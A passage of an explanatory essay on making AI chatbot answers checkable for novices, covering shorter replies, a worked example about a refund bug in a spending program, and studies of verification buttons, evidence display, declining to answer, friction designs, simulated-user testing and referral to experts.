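OpenAI has also been making its models' answers shorter. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a February 2026 update that more reliably put the most important information first, and a May update that produced fewer overly long or bullet-heavy replies. On the day the new Model Spec came out, the company made GPT-6's chat replies more concise for Free and Go users and people who had not signed in, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, but did not change the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans.

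First-time AI users are presumably more common among people who have not signed in, so many first-time users now get the shorter replies. The notes on these updates do not cover how much readers know, or whether people found the new replies easier to understand or check.

Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* that the model writes more concisely by default, and that OpenAI suggests developers revisit prompts telling it to be concise. A company that kept such a prompt might give its newest customers answers that are too brief for them.

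### One answer written three ways

Suppose the beginner compares the program's total with the bank statement, finds it too high and asks the AI why. A long reply might read:

> A program's total might not match a bank statement for several reasons. Banks format their files differently, and many put purchases, refunds, transfers and fees in the same column. Some show refunds as negative numbers, while others show every amount as positive and use a second column for the type of transaction. Your program reads each row, converts the amount to a number and adds it to a running total, so refunds increase the total when they should reduce it. Dates can also cause differences, because a purchase on the last day of the month may appear on the next statement. Rounding is unlikely to matter here. You could switch to the pandas library, which makes it easier to group transactions, and add error handling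 in case the file contains blank rows.

An expert might prefer a short reply:

> Sign error: your accumulator doesn't branch on transaction type. Negate credits before summing.

A third version begins with a plain answer and leaves the rest for later:

> Your program adds refunds to your spending, but it should subtract them. If you spent £50 and got £20 back, it reports £70 instead of £30. This assumes your bank's file lists refunds as positive numbers. You can check by looking at one refund in the file. If it has a minus sign, the problem is somewhere else. You can ask for the line to change, or for an explanation of how the program could tell a refund from a purchase.

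The long reply contains the right explanation, but the beginner has to pick it out from dates, rounding and a library they have never heard of. Participants in Bean and colleagues' medical study did little better than chance at a similar task. The 13-word reply is quick to read and an engineer could act on it immediately, but the beginner would have to look up most of it and could not tell whether it was right.

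The third reply is about six times as long as the second, but it is the easiest for the beginner to check, because they can do the sum with £50 and £20 in their head and look for a minus sign in the file. It does leave things out, though. If the real cause were a purchase the bank had moved to the next statement, only the long reply would have covered it.

Researchers have tested parts of this design separately. Li and colleagues tested plain wording, but with only five novices. Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggests that stating uncertainty helps when it matches the model's own confidence. The main uncertainty stated in the third reply is useful only if the model has identified the right one, and a model that misunderstands the file may name the wrong one.

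None of these experiments tested the last part, in which people get a short first answer and ask for more detail if they want it. Balepur and colleagues came fairly close with their chatbot that gave only short snippets. But the students who used it also had to write most of the code themselves, so the short snippets may not be why they understood their programs better.

Giving detail in stages does not make the detail more accurate. With the figures from the earlier 40-claim example, a beginner who stops after a first answer of five claims has an 8 percent chance of missing at least one error. One who asks for the other 35 has the same 48 percent chance as someone who reads all 40 at once, unless reading in small pieces helps them catch more errors. If reading this way doubled the share of errors they caught, from 20 to 40 percent, the risk would fall to about 38 percent.

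Many people may also never ask for the rest. In Kim and colleagues' study, explanations made participants less inclined to ask a follow-up question. A good plain answer could have the same effect by seeming complete.

Offers of more detail can also become a way to keep people chatting. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of its models to reduce teaser-style phrases, including "If you want…". The third reply avoids this by naming what the beginner can ask for. It has to state the assumption about positive numbers before that offer, because a beginner who doesn't know that banks record refunds in different ways wouldn't think to ask about it.

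## Checking aids, added effort and testing before release

The beginner could check the plain reply about refunds by looking for a minus sign in the bank file. Most answers don't come with such a check, but the companies that build AI products can add one. They can show evidence beside the answer, have the AI decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, or slow users down so that they think before accepting an answer. All of these either take up the user's time or reduce the help they get, and some require knowledge that a novice lacks.

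### A button that looks for evidence

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one prompt from a prepared list and got false information back. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Some people had a chattier version of the assistant than others, and each person also had one of four kinds of help with checking:

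- no help at all
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that checked whether evidence supported the reply, which people could click or ignore
- a similar button that they had to click before they could continue.

People found the chattier assistant more credible, even when its claims were absurd. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half clicked it when doing so was optional.

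People who clicked the button may have been more suspicious to begin with. The experiment also used only false replies, so it cannot show whether the button helped people tell true from false or just made them doubt everything.

Still, this kind of aid suits novices, because the button looks things up for them and they need no knowledge of cancer. It depends on a reliable checker, though. A company that had one could run it on every answer before anyone saw it, instead of leaving it to the half of users who click the button.

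### The people who never check

People's habits seem to determine whether they check a chatbot's answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered each one and was wrong half the time. Every page had a web search button, and a browser extension recorded which sites people opened.

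Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. The chatbot's accuracy had no measurable effect on whether people checked. Those who generally trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, so the people who use an optional checking aid may mostly be those who already have doubts.

Extra visits to ordinary websites made no clear difference to accuracy, whether the chatbot was right or wrong. When it was wrong, a quick search could have confirmed its answer, because the researchers took the wrong answers from common mistakes in search results. That would not explain the lack of improvement when the chatbot was right. Consulting another AI was associated with higher accuracy, but mainly when the first chatbot was right. When it was wrong, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

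When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the subject were less likely to find the right answer. People who reported knowing more about AI did better on these questions. This suggests that first-time AI users may need help checking answers even in subjects they know.

### Evidence beside the answer

A product can also put the evidence next to the claim. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30 percent of the facts were wrong. A third of the participants could open the whole article, a third saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI.

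| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Judged correctly | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Rejected right answers | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

The groups' overall accuracy differed so little that chance could explain it, but they made very different mistakes. People who saw explanations accepted most of the wrong answers. Those who saw paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected more right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs sometimes lacked the detail they needed.

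This was a harsh test of explanations because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but instructed that AI to justify the answer. The AI sometimes argued against wrong answers anyway. An AI told to look for mistakes might have helped more.

The type of evidence mattered most for lists and summaries, which resemble long answers more than single facts do. At the speeds in the table, checking a long answer with 40 claims would take about 31 minutes with the whole article and 22 minutes with the paragraphs. Irons and colleagues excluded work by people who apparently hadn't opened the evidence, so these times are based on people who used it.

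The participants didn't need to know anything about conservation, since they only had to compare a claim with a text written for the general public. That is encouraging for novices who have a trustworthy source in plain language. But the beginner with the spending program might be given three paragraphs of Python documentation that they can't understand.

### Declining to answer

An AI that declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong gives novices a warning they couldn't produce themselves. But people who are refused an answer may become less willing to take the advice they do get. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this in an experiment in which 455 people each made eight financial decisions, such as which credit card to take.

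One group got AI advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, and this group saw "No advice available" for two of the eight decisions. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on those.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
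|---|---|---|
| People who felt expert (115) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else (340) | 73% | 68% |

The two groups reacted differently, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, although the 5-point drop among people who did not feel expert could easily be chance by itself. People's performance before seeing any advice did not predict how they reacted to the silences, so their reaction depended on how expert they felt.

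Having the AI sometimes decline to give advice seems to have kept self-rated experts from losing patience. As the decisions went on, their acceptance of corrections to their wrong answers fell from 57 to 41 percent among those who always got advice, but rose from 61 to 67 percent among those whose AI sometimes declined. Self-rated experts also found the advice less of a mental burden when the AI sometimes declined, while everyone else found it just as burdensome.

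People who know they are new to a subject therefore cannot expect the same benefit. They also had nothing to gain when advice was withheld in the experiment, because the withheld advice was as sound as the rest. A real system would be designed to withhold bad advice.

Even then, withholding the same answer can help an expert and hurt a novice. In the earlier invented example, the expert needed a more accurate AI than the novice did to benefit. If the AI has a 45 percent chance of being right about something, seeing its answer lowers the expert's chance of being right from 85 percent to 82 percent but raises the novice's from 40 percent to 49 percent.

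The calculation treats a wrong answer from the AI as no worse than a wrong guess the person makes alone. That may not hold for a question about a drug dose, where a confident wrong answer might keep a novice from asking a pharmacist. Declining to answer is then much safer, provided the AI also tells the person where to get help.

The AI rarely needs to withhold all of a long answer. It could write the spending program and add that it cannot tell how the bank records refunds. The beginner would still get most of the help and would know which line to test. However, Wolczynski and colleagues tested only withholding the whole answer.

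### Slowing people down

Designers call deliberate obstacles in a product *friction*. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) tested six kinds of friction on 24 people. Each participant wrote one paragraph of 50 to 80 words with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. They rated how much each text felt like their own, and later tried to recall what they had written and pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

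| Design | Increase in sense of ownership (5-point scale) | Better recall | Better recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI replies only with questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Requests need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the request | 1.92 | Yes | No |
| The AI writes one sentence per reply | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
| The reply disappears after 15 seconds until the user reveals it again | 1.21 | Yes | No |
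| The user drafts an answer before the AI replies | 1.04 | No | No |
| The reply is visible only while the user holds down four keys | 1.00 | Yes | No |

The comparisons are with the ordinary chatbot, and "no" means that any improvement could have been due to chance. All six designs increased people's workload and slowed them down. People took about three minutes per paragraph with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with the slowest design.

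All six also took longer on average than writing without AI, and people who wrote without AI had the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall. Someone who can already write the paragraph has little reason to use a chatbot that slows them down, though a novice who cannot do the task alone has more reason to accept the extra time.

Some of the extra effort was wasted. One person met the 20-word minimum by typing repeated letters, and people whose replies kept disappearing complained that they were dealing with the interface instead of developing their ideas.

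The one-sentence design is the most relevant to long answers. People sent this chatbot about six messages, compared with two for the ordinary one, and often divided the task themselves. One person asked about the advantages of nuclear power, then the disadvantages, then how to overcome them. So people will build up an answer in pieces, at least when the chatbot gives them only one sentence at a time.

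Chen and Gero did not test whether participants caught more errors. The topics required no factual knowledge, and 23 of the 24 participants had already used AI for writing. Feeling that a text is your own does not protect you from its errors, and might make you less willing to question the text.

Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, review earlier research in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced overreliance, but often made the system less usable or less satisfying. Most of that research used decisions with a clear right answer. The paper's own design shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. In a trial with four students, it seemed to make them more aware of what they had borrowed, but it could not show whether the borrowed parts were true.

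### Extra time without knowing what to check

Friction may make people check more of an answer, but it does not help them recognise an error when they reach it. In the earlier example, an expert who checked half the work instead of a tenth caught 45 percent of all errors instead of 9 percent. A novice who recognises 20 percent of the errors they reach would go from 2 percent to 10 percent by making the same change.

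A delay therefore best suits experienced people who skim. Novices need a task they can do during the pause. Before showing the program, the AI could ask the beginner to work out the total for a £50 purchase and a £20 refund, then show the program's total beside theirs. This resembles the design in which people draft an answer first, except that the AI tells them what to work out.

Questions from the AI could work in a similar way, as long as they are specific. A beginner can answer "How does your bank show a refund?" without any programming knowledge, but "Have you considered the edge cases?" is no use to someone who doesn't know what an edge case is. However, an AI that has misunderstood the file may ask about the wrong thing, and the beginner would then spend the extra time checking a part that was already right.

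### Tests with real novices

The best way to find out whether novices can use such a product is to watch them try. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, exam scores and simulated patients did not predict where real people went wrong. Simulated users have done badly in other tests too.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight, with an AI agent, and compared them with 31 AI models that played the customer. The simulated customers gave more of the necessary information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they changed course without objecting. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with them than with real people. The simulated customers also rated the agent more favourably than real people did.

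A simulated customer who states everything at once is a poor substitute for a novice, who often doesn't know which facts matter. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so simulators may not improve just because models do. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users were the least accurate stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

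Simulations do no better at predicting when people will rely on an answer. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used simulated users to repeat an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to use it or look the question up. The most accurate simulated user was off by 22.5 percentage points on average, and one never relied on the AI. They tested only fairly small models that anyone can download, so the best current models might come closer.

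Simulated users can still find crashes and confusing replies cheaply, but evidence that a product is safe for inexperienced people has to come from testing it with them. The testers should include people new to the subject and people new to AI. A short quiz is a better way to identify those new to the subject than asking people to rate themselves.

The tests also have to measure how well people judge the answers. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people found the AI explanations more useful than the whole article, although the explanations led them to accept more than twice as many wrong answers. A company that measured only satisfaction would have picked the aid that led people to accept the most wrong answers. Testers should therefore see both right answers and answers with planted errors, so that the company can count how many errors they catch and how many right answers they reject.

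Such a test doesn't have to be very large. If novices catch 20 percent of planted errors with one design and 40 percent with another, about 80 people per design, each judging one faulty answer, would usually be enough to detect the difference. Ruling out rare but dangerous mistakes is much harder. If 300 novices use a product and none makes a dangerous mistake, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. Companies therefore need to keep looking for such mistakes after release.

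### Automatic tests and referral to a person

Tests with novices can show that people miss certain errors, but developers then have to change the product to address them. The case for automatic tests and for referring people to an expert is inferred from the evidence on what novices miss, since none of these experiments tried either as a condition of release.

Automatic tests are the more attractive of the two because they require no effort from the user. A legal assistant could look up every case it cites in a court database and remove any it couldn't find. Schwartz would then never have seen *Varghese*. A coding assistant could run its program on a few transactions and show the results in plain words, so the beginner could compare them with what the bank did.

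A test like this covers only what its designers thought of. Looking up a cited case shows that it exists, but not that it supports the lawyer's argument. A novice may also take "all tests passed" to mean that everything is right, so the product should show what it tested.

Where no automatic test is good enough and a mistake could do serious harm, the remaining option is to refer the person to someone qualified. It is safer to decide in advance which subjects and warning signs lead to a referral than to wait for novices to ask or rely only on the AI's own confidence. Novices may not realise that vomiting after a missed insulin injection is an emergency, and a confident answer can be wrong.

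Referral works only if someone is available. A service that handled a million questions a day and referred 2 percent of them would need more than 400 people working eight-hour days if each referral took ten minutes. Companies will be tempted to tell users to "consult a professional" instead, which does little for someone who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get an appointment.

### The cost to capable users and novices

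A common objection is that such measures slow down people who don't need them and deny novices useful help, and the experiments partly support it. Suppose an AI gets 95 of 100 answers right and people judge them as they did in Irons and colleagues' study. With the three paragraphs, they would accept one of the five wrong answers and reject 15 right ones. With the AI explanations, they would accept three wrong answers and reject two right ones. The paragraphs would be the better aid only if accepting a wrong answer were at least six or seven times as bad as rejecting a right one.

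That is plausible for drug doses and implausible for recipes. The same goes for time. If a check takes *t* minutes, an answer contains a serious error with probability *p*, and the check raises the chance of catching it by *g*, checking is worthwhile when the error would cost more than

*t* / (*pg*)

For a five-minute check, a 2 percent error rate and a 40-point improvement, the threshold is 625 minutes, or about ten hours. An error in a tax return might easily waste that much time, but one in a birthday poem would not. If a better model made a tenth as many errors, the threshold would rise to about 100 hours. The case for slowing people down therefore gets weaker as AI improves, except where a mistake could be very harmful.

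Capable users can ignore optional checks, but novices can turn them off just as easily, and the people who trust the AI most are the least likely to use them. Chen and Gero's participants often wanted to turn the obstacles on and off, and OpenAI has offered a study mode of this kind in ChatGPT since July 2025.

It makes more sense to base the checks on the stakes. A product could leave checks optional for most requests and require them of all users for the few where an error would be expensive or dangerous. Even experienced users might accept an extra minute of checking before a program deletes files or sends a payment. Tests that run before the answer appears are better still, because they can protect beginners without taking up any of the experts' attention.
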